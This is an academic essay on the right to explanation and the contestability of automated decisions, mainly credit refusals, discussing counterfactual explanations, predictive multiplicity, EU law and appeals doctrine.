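The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts most of these motives but argues that they call for reasons, in the sense in which people have reasons, and that automated systems may be unable to give them. In her example, a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. That might help her next time, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why loan history made a difference. A long loan history could show that a person uses credit responsibly, or it could just correlate with being rich. Taylor says that asking a machine-learning system for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained.

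In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of aims and beliefs is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* rejects this view, arguing that a motivating reason involves attitudes and that nothing inside a black-box model could ground them.

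Taylor seems to be right about the model, but the applicant can put her question to the bank. People there chose what the model should predict and which facts it could use. If they can't say why it should use loan history, they have not justified using it. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret too. But reasons kept secret still exist, so this is a good argument for making companies disclose them.

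Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if we know this, we could write the rules ourselves and do without machine learning. But a lender can know that income and debts are acceptable without knowing which weights best predict repayment.

### Cost, usefulness and understanding

Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would require an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else, because nobody ever demanded such scrutiny of actuaries or bank managers. Vredenburgh answers that high-level rules are easy to state and that the law already requires explanations in many places. American lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Her reply works well against the objection that explanation would be impossibly expensive, but less well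 when a model is so complex that any simple statement of its rules is partly false. She concedes that a misleading simplification can give people an illusion of understanding.

Taylor would rather judge systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she thinks that is enough to act on, whatever the cause. Her method is better for finding patterns, which no applicant can see from her own letter, but it works poorly for people like Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, because auditors could find very few errors in a million reports without ever mentioning her.

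Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) admit in *No right to an explanation* that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision. They consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. In other cases, they argue, the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

How much the rarity of errors matters depends on what each explanation costs. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and bases 100 of the refusals on errors in their files. Nobody knows in advance which 100, so the lender must explain all 10,000. If software writes each explanation for \$1, exposing one error costs \$100, assuming that everyone recognises the error in her own file. If an employee spends an hour on each explanation at \$40, exposing one error costs \$4,000. The objection that errors are too rare to justify explanations is therefore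 weakest for the automated decisions that started the debate.

Grote and Paulo (2025), whose argument Huang and Grote summarise, doubt that ordinary people can use the algorithmic explanations they get. Interpreting them correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field, and most applicants have neither. The natural reply is Vredenburgh's proposal to provide experts free of charge. Caseworkers can play this role, and they can also notice when many clients have the same problem. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to call and ask which signature was missing. Caseworkers cost money, so this reply partly concedes the objection about cost, but a public body that saved money by removing its caseworkers is in a weak position to raise that objection.

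### A double standard for machines

In another 2019 paper, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent can sincerely say he refused her because of her debts, even if her accent influenced him. Nobody asks him to explain how his brain reached the decision, so it seems unfair to demand a full account of a model's inner workings.

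Vredenburgh can accept the charge of inconsistency and answer it by raising the standard for people, since her argument covers any opaque bureaucracy. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and hold that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. One reason to think so is that a bad formula affects everyone who applies, while the officer's dislike of an accent affects only the people who sit at his desk. Another is that software can be easier to test, because the bank can change one fact in the file and run the model again, which it can't do with the officer. The objection still limits the duty to explain. The bank owes the applicant the kind of reasons a good loan officer would give, but needn't explain the role of every parameter.

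### One refusal and several counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are based on rerunning the model with one fact changed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised them in 2017, partly because a lender can produce them without explaining its model's internal workings. They are also easy to grasp, since research that Huang and Grote cite suggests children learn to reason this way between the ages of five and twelve.

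Suppose the bank's formula near the applicant's file is

$$p = 0.65 + 0.025d + 0.01m + 0.025h + 0.01s,$$

where $d$ is how many thousand dollars less she owes, $m$ is how many thousand more she earns in a year, $h$ is how many years longer she has had a credit account, and $s$ is how many thousand more she has in savings. She needs 0.70. Any of these would get her there:

- owing \$2,000 less;
- earning \$5,000 more;
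- having had an account for two more years;
- having \$5,000 more in savings.

All four statements are true. To pick one, software usually looks for the smallest change, which requires a way of comparing dollars with years. A common method divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that fact. If they typically differ by \$5,000 in debt, \$20,000 in income, ten years of credit history and \$5,000 in savings, the four changes have sizes 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 1. The smallest is the two years of credit history, so she would learn that she should have opened an account two years earlier, which she can't do now. She could wait two years, but she needs the loan now, and the bank may have a different model by then.

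Software can leave out facts that nobody can change, but its advice can still fail. Suppose the bank advises her to owe \$2,000 less, and she pays off that amount from her savings. The lower debt adds 0.05 to her score, but the lower savings take away 0.02. Her new score is 0.68, and the bank refuses her again. Each \$1,000 of debt she pays off from savings raises her score by only 0.015, so she would have to pay off about \$3,334. Karimi and colleagues (2021) concluded more generally that a counterfactual describes a different file without saying how to get there, because changing one fact tends to change others. They recommend modelling those connections and looking for the least demanding action instead of the nearest file.

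Advice of that kind gives her recourse, and Huang and Grote describe two accounts of why recourse matters. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that people can't make long-term plans when institutions set them back unpredictably. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) think recourse should give people real options, meaning several routes that suit different circumstances. On either account, the bank should probably also say how long its advice will hold. If it raises its threshold to 0.75 while she spends a year paying off debt, the explanation won't have helped her, even though it was true when she got it.

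### Who chooses what she hears

A bank that can give several true explanations can choose the one that suits it. If it sells debt consolidation, it may prefer to mention the applicant's debts. If it doesn't want her to reapply, it can mention the length of her credit history. Suppose moving to a neighbouring postcode would also have raised her score to 0.70. In a segregated city, where postcodes can stand in for race, a lawyer would most want to see that counterfactual, and the bank has the strongest reason to omit it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this explanation hacking. Checking the accuracy of the bank's letters would not expose it, because the explanations they give are true.

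They propose requiring the explanation that best conveys the reasons for the decision. Huang and Grote object that a person should be able to complain if changing only her race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for the refusal. Giving everyone every counterfactual would not solve the problem either, because combinations of characteristics can matter when each one alone does not. Three protected characteristics produce seven combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023. It would be more practical to require the deployer to publish in advance how it selects explanations, and to have a regulator test for discrimination.

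The choice of explanation can also serve third parties. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes funding explanations by combining them with targeted advertising. An applicant who is told she needs another qualification might then see an advertisement for a course, and she would have reason to wonder whether the explanation was chosen to match the advertisement.

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations are a problem even when they are given in good faith. Whoever selects the counterfactual gains power over the person who follows it, because that person must take it on authority. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to do to keep their child. It could suggest anything from being punctual for appointments to moving to another home, and with so much at stake the parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the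 advice made no sense to them. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public instead, by standards that citizens settle politically. That would give the public more control over the system, but the parents would still need to know what the authority believes about them. Her proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to explanations of individual cases than as a replacement for them.

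### Gaming

Deployers also have a legitimate reason to say little. If the bank tells the applicant that \$5,000 more in savings would be enough, she could borrow the money from her brother for a week, show the bank the balance, and get the loan. Her chance of repaying it would not have improved. If many applicants did this, the score would no longer predict who repays.

Vredenburgh replies that institutions should tell people what causes the outcome the institution cares about. She notes that if a ranking uses recreational facilities as a stand-in for student welfare, a university could rise in it by building them without making its students better off. Someone who learns what makes borrowers repay will work on that. This only partly works, because the bank's model would still reward a balance raised with borrowed money. The bank can fix this by using the average balance over six months,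 and the threat of gaming gives it a reason to do so.

The objection that explanations help people game the system has more force in fraud detection, where some of the people who ask for an explanation are trying to steal. If a company reveals that its software flags detours of more than three kilometres, dishonest drivers will keep their detours just under that limit. An honest driver needs to know which of her trips looked suspicious so that she can explain, for example, that a bridge was closed, but she doesn't need to know the limit. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold thresholds in such cases, but seldom a reason to withhold the facts about the person's own file.

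### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation (Babic and Cohen, 2024). A right to an explanation of the decision reached is mentioned only in Recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

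The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the European right to an explanation now has substantive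 content.

The ruling requires an explanation of the case and enough information about the system to make sense of it. It doesn't specify which counterfactual companies must choose, so a bank could still pick the one that suits it. It also doesn't clearly require a justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that lenders owe one anyway, consisting of the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them. European guidelines partly support this, because under them deployers should say why they consider each category of data relevant. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, under rules that member states must apply from 20 November 2026.

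Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because the decision needn't be solely automated. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that score people's creditworthiness, so an applicant is covered even if her score goes to a bank employee. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could probably do this without explaining why its model weights debts as it does. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a legal article that shares its main title with Vredenburgh's, argues that Article 86 is promising but structurally weak, especially on enforcement and accountability.

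It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 belongs to its chapter on enforcement and remedies, which suggests that the right already applies. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk under the Act until the postponed rules apply. An applicant who wants an explanation before then is safer asking under Article 15 of the GDPR, provided that the refusal of her application counts as an automated decision.

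## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A bank can explain a refusal clearly and still be wrong. If it tells an applicant that her income was too low, and she knows she earns more than the bank thinks, she will want the refusal withdrawn. Seeking that withdrawal is contestation, whereas recourse means treating the refusal as correct and helping her do better next time.

A person usually needs different information to contest a decision than to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote point out that advice for next time should concern facts the person can change, such as their savings. A complaint of discrimination typically concerns facts they can't easily change, such as their race or age, because those facts should not have mattered. A single counterfactual explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

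Contesting a decision also puts the burden of proof on the person contesting it, who has to find the error herself. When she instead asks the bank to justify its system, the bank and its developers have to show that the system is reliable.

### A narrow account and a broad one

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They count a demand for a review, correction or rerun as a demand for revocation. Experts may help the person interpret the information.

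Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, use "contestable" much more broadly, to describe a system that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. They also want the people affected and the people in charge to exchange arguments about the case, so a complaints form that produces a standard reply would not be enough.

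The narrow account is easier to apply to a particular refusal, because one can check what the applicant received and whether she could use it. But it misses the case where a bank gives her everything she needs and then ignores her letter contesting the refusal. The broad account covers that case, though it includes so much that it gives less guidance about what the bank should send her.

Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no human took part in the decision. They acknowledge that an employee can misuse a good score or make up for a bad one. An applicant whose score went to an employee would therefore need to know both how the model produced the score and what the employee did with it.

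### Enough to start a review, enough to win it

Evidence can be strong enough to make a bank review its decision without being strong enough to change it. Huang and Grote call the first threshold the triggering standard and the second the overturn standard. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and their definition of contestability requires only information that meets this standard.

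Getting a decision reviewed can require less evidence than getting it overturned. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. A review would cost the bank \$40, a wrong refusal would cost her \$1,000, and a review always finds the error if there is one. If a dollar counts the same for both, a review is worth holding whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. To overturn the refusal, the bank needs reason to think that her probability of repaying reaches its threshold of 70%. A payslip that contradicts the bank's file can therefore justify a review before anyone knows whether it is enough to overturn the refusal.

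The gap between the standards matters because the bank holds most of the evidence. If she had to prove her case before the bank opened the file, she would nearly always lose.

### Three senses of the right decision

The word "wrong" is ambiguous here. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates three decisions that people easily confuse. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let $x$ be her true values for the features the bank uses, and $\tilde{x}$ the values in its file. The true probability that someone with her features repays is $p(x)$, the model's estimate is $\hat{p}$, and the threshold is $t$.

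- The **normatively correct** decision is to lend if $y = 1$.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is to lend if $p(x) \ge t$.
- The **actual** decision is to lend if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) \ge t$.

"Normatively" refers to the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is a good one. If the bank refuses 100 applicants who each have a true 0.65 probability of repaying, as in the earlier example, every refusal is epistemically correct but about 65 are normatively wrong, a risk the bank accepted when it chose its threshold.

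A refused borrower cannot show that she would have repaid, because she never got the loan. Usually the most she can do is show that the bank underestimated her chance of repaying. She can't do that if she would have repaid only because of an unforeseeable windfall, such as a lottery win. A student accused of cheating is in a better position, because the accusation is about a past act, and her drafts may show whether she did it.

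### Why a strange explanation proves little

An absurd explanation looks like good evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. Such similar requests should presumably get the same answer, and asking for more money should not help.

If the two requests do deserve the same decision, then one of the model's decisions is wrong, but it could be the acceptance. In an example adapted from the same paper, the bank's threshold for lending is a 0.50 probability of repaying. One person's true probability is 0.20, and the model estimates 0.40 and refuses her. Her neighbour's true probability is 0.26, but the model estimates 0.52 and accepts him. The bank should have refused both, so if it corrects the model, he loses his loan and she is still refused.

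Other methods of explanation have similar limits. LIME makes many small changes to a file, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. For the German applicant, it gave the loan amount a positive weight, which suggests that larger requests raised his score. If larger loans are in fact riskier, some of the model's estimates near his file are wrong, but the decisions could all still be right. Suppose the model estimates 0.50 for one request and 0.55 for a slightly larger one, when the true figures are 0.52 and 0.51. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 should refuse both requests under either set of figures.

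A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to determine the model's answer in nearby cases. One model in the paper refused everyone who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose experienced lenders know that such people are good borrowers if they have enough savings. Then the model is wrong about some people near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that Anchors, too, reveal only an error somewhere among nearby cases. This is true if the applicant lacks the savings. If she has them, the model was wrong to refuse her, but she could have argued that from the lenders' rule without the anchor.

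Most models make errors somewhere, so a strange explanation is at best a reason to look further, and perhaps to doubt the whole model. The model that refused the German applicant was right about 68% of the time. A bank that accepted everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One comes from retraining the model. Developers make choices that the data don't settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. This is called predictive multiplicity.

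Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 65 refuse the applicant while 35 accept her. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, the 35 are wrong. If acceptance is correct, the 65 are wrong. Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{accept}),\, P(\text{refuse})\},$$

where the probabilities describe a model drawn at random from those the bank's process could have produced. The 100 models give an estimated bound of 0.35, though another 100 could easily give 0.30 or 0.40. The result assumes that her file is accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

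It is tempting to conclude that her refusal has at least a 35% chance of being wrong, but this doesn't follow. The bound describes the process before anyone knows which model the bank will use. Take 1,000 applicants with the same 65–35 split, and suppose that refusal is correct for 800 of them. If the bank picks a model at random for each applicant, it can expect these results:

| | Refused | Accepted |
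|---|---|---|
| Refusal is correct | 520 | 280 |
| Acceptance is correct | 130 | 70 |

The bank makes 410 errors in 1,000 decisions, or 41%, which is consistent with the bound. But only 130 of its 650 refusals, or 20%, are wrong. If refusal were correct for all 1,000 applicants, none of the refusals would be wrong, but the bank would still be wrong about the 350 applicants it approved, an error rate of 35%.

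The bound also doesn't depend on which side has the majority. It is 0.35 whether 35 models accept her or 65 do, yet her case is much stronger if 65 accept her and the bank happened to use one of the others. The bank should therefore tell her whether most of the models accept or refuse her. If 65 refuse her, a majority vote would turn her down again, so the disagreement is a good reason to review the decision but not to overturn it.

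A reviewer should also check how much the applicant's scores vary. If they all lie between 0.68 and 0.71, she is a borderline case. If they range from 0.40 to 0.90, the bank knows little about people like her and should look for more information. She might also complain that she was refused the loan because of a random number. That complaint has some merit even if nobody can show that the refusal was wrong, though any threshold will separate people who are almost alike.

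### When the file is wrong

Suppose instead that an employee typed the applicant's income as 24,000 when it was 42,000. In the earlier formula for her score, each extra \$1,000 of yearly income adds 0.01. If that rate still holds at an income this far from the one in her original file, the correction raises her score from 0.65 to 0.83, well above the threshold.

This is the simplest way to get a decision reversed. She needs to prove her income, and the bank needs to rerun the model, but neither has to understand how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the argument assumes the model is correct. To reject the argument on that ground, a bank would have to question the model it relies on.

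Correcting an error doesn't always change the result. If the file had listed her income as 40,000, the correction would raise her score only to 0.67, and the bank would refuse her again. She would be right to want the record corrected, but she would not have shown that she should get the loan.

A person contesting a decision also has to discover the error. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would alert her only if it mentioned that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details, which is simpler and catches errors that nobody suspected.

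### When the file leaves something out

Suppose the file is accurate and the model is as good as its data allow. The file shows that the applicant missed three payments last spring. She has a hospital letter showing that she was in intensive care at the time, and she has since returned to work. The model has no input for why a payment was missed.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence if it changes which decision the evidence supports. Perhaps 65 in 100 people with her file repay, but 85 in 100 do when the missed payments were due to a short illness. Given the fuller evidence, the bank should lend to her. In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that a vegan is at risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron.

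The bank has no model that can process hospital letters, so nobody can calculate the 0.85. The applicant has to argue that the letter makes enough difference, and somebody at the bank has to judge whether she is right.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that extra evidence never raises the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the bank makes the best use of it. The proof works for a lending threshold of 0.50 but can fail at 0.70. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.72 probability of repaying, so the bank lends to all of them and 28 default. New evidence then shows that the probability is 0.80 for 50 of them and 0.64 for the other 50. The bank now lends only to the first 50, of whom 10 default, and turns away 32 people who would have repaid, so its wrong decisions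 rise from 28 to 42.

But if the bank gains \$300 on a good loan and loses \$700 on a default, its expected profit has risen from \$2,000 to \$5,000. So the bank has a reason to consider extra evidence, because doing so serves its own aims better, but some applicants will do worse.

Applicants also choose what to send. Someone whose medical records suggest she will soon be unable to work is unlikely to volunteer them, so the bank can't treat the letters it receives as a fair sample. The bail studies also suggest that people often use extra facts badly. Someone who can change the decision should read the hospital letter carefully, but the letter shouldn't automatically reverse the refusal.

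### Scores that nobody could check

Each of these challenges depends on information that the deployer may not want to share, or may not have. In 2012, Houston's school district began evaluating teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS Institute that estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results. According to Courthouse News, the district soon announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret and would not share it with the teachers or the district, so neither could check the scores.

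The teachers' union and seven teachers sued the district in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017). A federal magistrate judge described a tension between companies' understandable secrecy about their algorithms and the constitutional right to due process, and he refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that a score might be wrong for many reasons, including data-entry mistakes.

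The teachers complained that they had no way to find out whether their scores were wrong. The judge thought this was serious enough for the case to continue, though he did not find that any particular score was wrong. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had accepted a secret formula partly because the defendant could check the answers and records that went into it.

The district settled in October 2017 and agreed to pay \$237,000 in legal costs. The national union, AFT, says the district agreed to restrict its use of such measures, while American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that it agreed to stop using the system. The settlement protected teachers from the scores but did not establish how much information would have made the scores a fair basis for dismissal.

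### A right to evidence

*Beyond Explanation*, by the independent researcher Matthew Stewart, proposes evidentiary rights that people could use without filing a lawsuit. An affected person could check that the system had the right data about her, compare her treatment with that of similar people, and test how the system responds to different data. Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. His main table gives these results for the 120 that had ended:

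| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Good explanations did not make up for a lack of access to evidence. In four cases, people had detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four challenges failed.

Access did not guarantee success either. All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms, and Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. That explanation doesn't fit at least one of them well, because the US Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* on whether the company had aided terrorism, not on Section 230. Even so, proof of what an algorithm did doesn't help if the law doesn't treat it as a wrong.

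The gap between 9% and the other success rates is weak evidence that access helps people win. Lawyers prefer strong cases, judges may allow more disclosure in them, and companies may settle to avoid embarrassing documents. Stewart accepts that such selection almost certainly explains the pattern. He also coded all the cases himself, and his tables give slightly different numbers of concluded cases. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Specific claims are more likely to succeed, so this rule would produce some of the gap even if access had no effect.

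His better argument, which does not depend on the figures, is that it is unfair for people to lose a challenge because they can't get the evidence, rather than because the evidence is against them. Many people now lose for this reason.

### Asking the model "what if"

What-if access lets the affected person submit altered versions of her file and see how the model scores them. She chooses the changes, instead of relying on the one the bank picks for a counterfactual explanation, so she can test the facts she suspects made the difference.

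Huang and Grote propose letting a person run a limited number of queries on the model, with help from a caseworker. Stewart suggests 50, which the person could request within 30 days of the decision and run on the version of the model that made it. In his example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, and she needs 0.60. She runs a query with her graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the year matters.

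Her result should trigger a review, but it doesn't prove that the employer discriminated. In another test, she replaces the older programming tools on her CV with newer ones and scores 0.69, but the employer could reasonably reply that these are different skills. Stewart likewise treats such results as grounds for an appeal that the employer can answer.

Many people would not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches who knows her habits but not which might be the cause. A caseworker who had seen similar refusals could suggest where to look.

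European law may already support some of this. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to express one's point of view should allow people to submit new evidence, and that its rules on information could cover letting them test how changes to their data would affect the result and telling them when models disagree. The first argument is stronger, since a right to express a view means little if the deployer can ignore what the person sends. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly supports the second, because the Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, though that doesn't clearly entitle them to choose which data to test.

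### Privacy, gaming and trade secrets

Huang and Grote warn that with enough answers from the model, people could reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. Limiting queries reduces this danger but also makes the applicant less likely to find what she needs. Letting her compare herself with other real applicants creates a more obvious problem, because their files are private.

Stewart thinks that 50 queries are too few to map a model with dozens of features. This is probably true, but a dishonest applicant only has to find one false file that the model accepts. Suppose she wants to know how much she must claim to have in savings, and the answer lies between \$0 and \$12,800. If she tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, she can find the answer to within \$100 in seven queries, so 50 queries are enough to do this for seven features. The bank therefore needs to verify what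 applicants tell it, whatever query limit it sets. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adjust their files strategically, so gaming can widen inequalities.

For fraud detection, where the risk is greater, Stewart would let licensed representatives run the tests on people's behalf. He warns that companies could make a system behave better in tests than with real applicants, much as some manufacturers have cheated on emissions tests, so he proposes that regulators run unannounced tests.

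What-if access reveals outputs rather than the formula, so it exposes less of a trade secret than full disclosure would. If a dispute depends on the formula itself, a trusted third party could inspect it in confidence, an option Alfrink and colleagues take from earlier research. In Houston, an inspector could have checked a teacher's score without giving the formula to SAS's competitors.

Supporting contestation is also expensive. Training 100 models costs more than training one, especially if each must meet the same fairness standards, and employees need time to read hospital letters. Stewart expects few people to use their rights, since about 200 million Americans with active credit files raise around 8 million disputes a year, or 4%. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a deployer can't support contestation, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all. That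 is a fair demand for decisions about mortgages or dismissals, but excessive for film suggestions.

### When the rule itself is wrong

So far the applicant has accepted the bank's rule and disputed its result. But suppose the bank's rule counts months of parental leave as unemployment. The bank has recorded her leave correctly, the model runs as intended, and every version of the model would reject her application. Her complaint is now that the rule is unfair, and none of the three kinds of evidence was designed to show unfairness in the rule itself.

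Freiesleben and colleagues choose to hold the deployer to its own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation and a bank can hardly object to standards it already accepts. They recognise that people may also challenge the standards themselves. For example, a student could admit to using AI in an exam but argue that the school shouldn't punish it. Huang and Grote would treat much of this kind of challenge as a question about justifying the system, while Alfrink and colleagues include it in contestability.

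*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a deployer write down its legal duties as precise conditions and, when someone contests a decision, check whether the system met them. The paper uses the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One condition might be that the range of prices for a class of seat stays within 30% of its average over the previous five years. A check can show whether the algorithm kept to that limit, but not whether the limit was too generous.

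To challenge a rule, people need evidence about its purpose and effects, and about whether a less harmful rule would work as well. The applicant's file contains little of this. She might need to know how often people who have taken parental leave repay their loans, and how many of the people the bank refuses are women. Alfrink and colleagues recommend that groups be able to seek explanations and bring challenges together, and that deployers publish individual appeals so that people can find others in the same position. They also want the people affected to debate the data and design before the system is used, because a rule is easier to change then than after the bank has used it to refuse thousands of people.

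### Designing a system that people can challenge

Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research on contestable AI and drew from it five features that a system should have. Applied to the loan, they might look like this:

| Feature | What it could mean for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Another organisation's system also scores her file, and a disagreement sends it to an employee |
| Interactive control | An employee can correct her income or add the hospital letter |
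| Explanations | She learns the reasons for the refusal, why the bank considers them good reasons, and how to object |
| Requests for human review | She, or someone acting for her, can ask a person to reconsider |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can examine how the bank built the system and how its errors compare with its employees' errors |

The features depend on each other. A second system may miss the income error if it uses the same file, but an employee who can see and correct the file might catch it. Asking for a review achieves little if the reviewer can't consider the hospital letter. The tools for scrutiny matter most to people who object to the parental-leave rule, because they need to see what happened to other applicants. Alfrink and colleagues present their list as a preliminary framework that needs testing in practice, so it is better for checking what a bank may have forgotten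 than for proving that its system is fair.

Most of these challenges depend on good records. Aler Tubella and colleagues recommend that deployers keep the original inputs and the version of the model that made the decision. If a bank retrains its model every month and deletes the old one, an applicant who complains in June can't test the model that refused her in April. Stewart would then presume in her favour, which would give the bank a reason to keep old versions.

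## How appeals correct errors and who should hear them

A payslip that proves an applicant's income helps her only if somebody at the bank reads it and can change the decision. One reason to give her an appeal is that the bank may have made a mistake that she is well placed to point out. She is also entitled to have somebody listen to what she has to say about a decision that affects her life. An appeal that corrects few errors may therefore still matter a great deal to the people who use it.

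### The balancing test

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone. George Eldridge received disability benefits. Officials looked at a questionnaire he had filled in and at medical reports, concluded that he could work again, and stopped his payments. He could get a full hearing only afterwards, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three things:

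- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- what the extra safeguard would cost the government, including staff time.

The Court used no formula, but one can write a crude version. If a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrong decision from $e_0$ to $e_1$, a wrong decision costs the person $L$, and the safeguard costs $c$ per case, it is worth having when

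$$(e_0 - e_1)L > c.$$

If a hearing would lower the chance of a wrong refusal from 8% to 2%, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant \$1,000, the hearing is worth up to \$60 per case.

The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than someone on welfare, because disability benefits don't depend on need. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the family had to sleep in one bed. The value of $L$ depends partly on when the hearing takes place, because a hearing a year later can restore the money but can't easily get the house back.

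### Letting people select themselves

The economist Steven Shavell asked in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) why a legal system should spend money on appeals rather than on better first decisions. He answered that the losing side often knows whether the court made a mistake. If people who were wronged appeal and the others don't, reviewers can concentrate on the cases the court got wrong.

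Suppose a reversal is worth \$1,000 to a refused applicant, and appeals succeed for 80% of people the bank wrongly refused and 10% of people it rightly refused. An appeal is then worth \$800 on average to a wrongly refused applicant and \$100 to a rightly refused one. If appealing costs between \$100 and \$800, counting fees and time, only wrongly refused applicants have a reason to appeal. Shavell suggests that fees or subsidies can help produce this separation.

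The model depends on applicants knowing roughly how strong their cases are. Someone who gets a refusal without reasons can't tell whether to expect \$800 or \$100, so good explanations make appeals work better, in addition to being owed for their own sake. The model also depends on wronged applicants being able to afford the fee. A \$300 fee would deter hopeless appeals, but also a woman with a strong case and \$50 in the bank. Making appeals free avoids this, but more people whom the bank was right to refuse would then appeal.

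### Being heard

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* balancing test leaves out much of what makes a procedure fair, including the dignity of the person it affects. If a review costs the bank \$40 and its average benefit to applicants is \$30, then under the test the bank shouldn't hold reviews. An applicant with a payslip would find this harder to accept than being refused a full trial, which she might agree the bank can't afford, because she is only asking someone to read one page.

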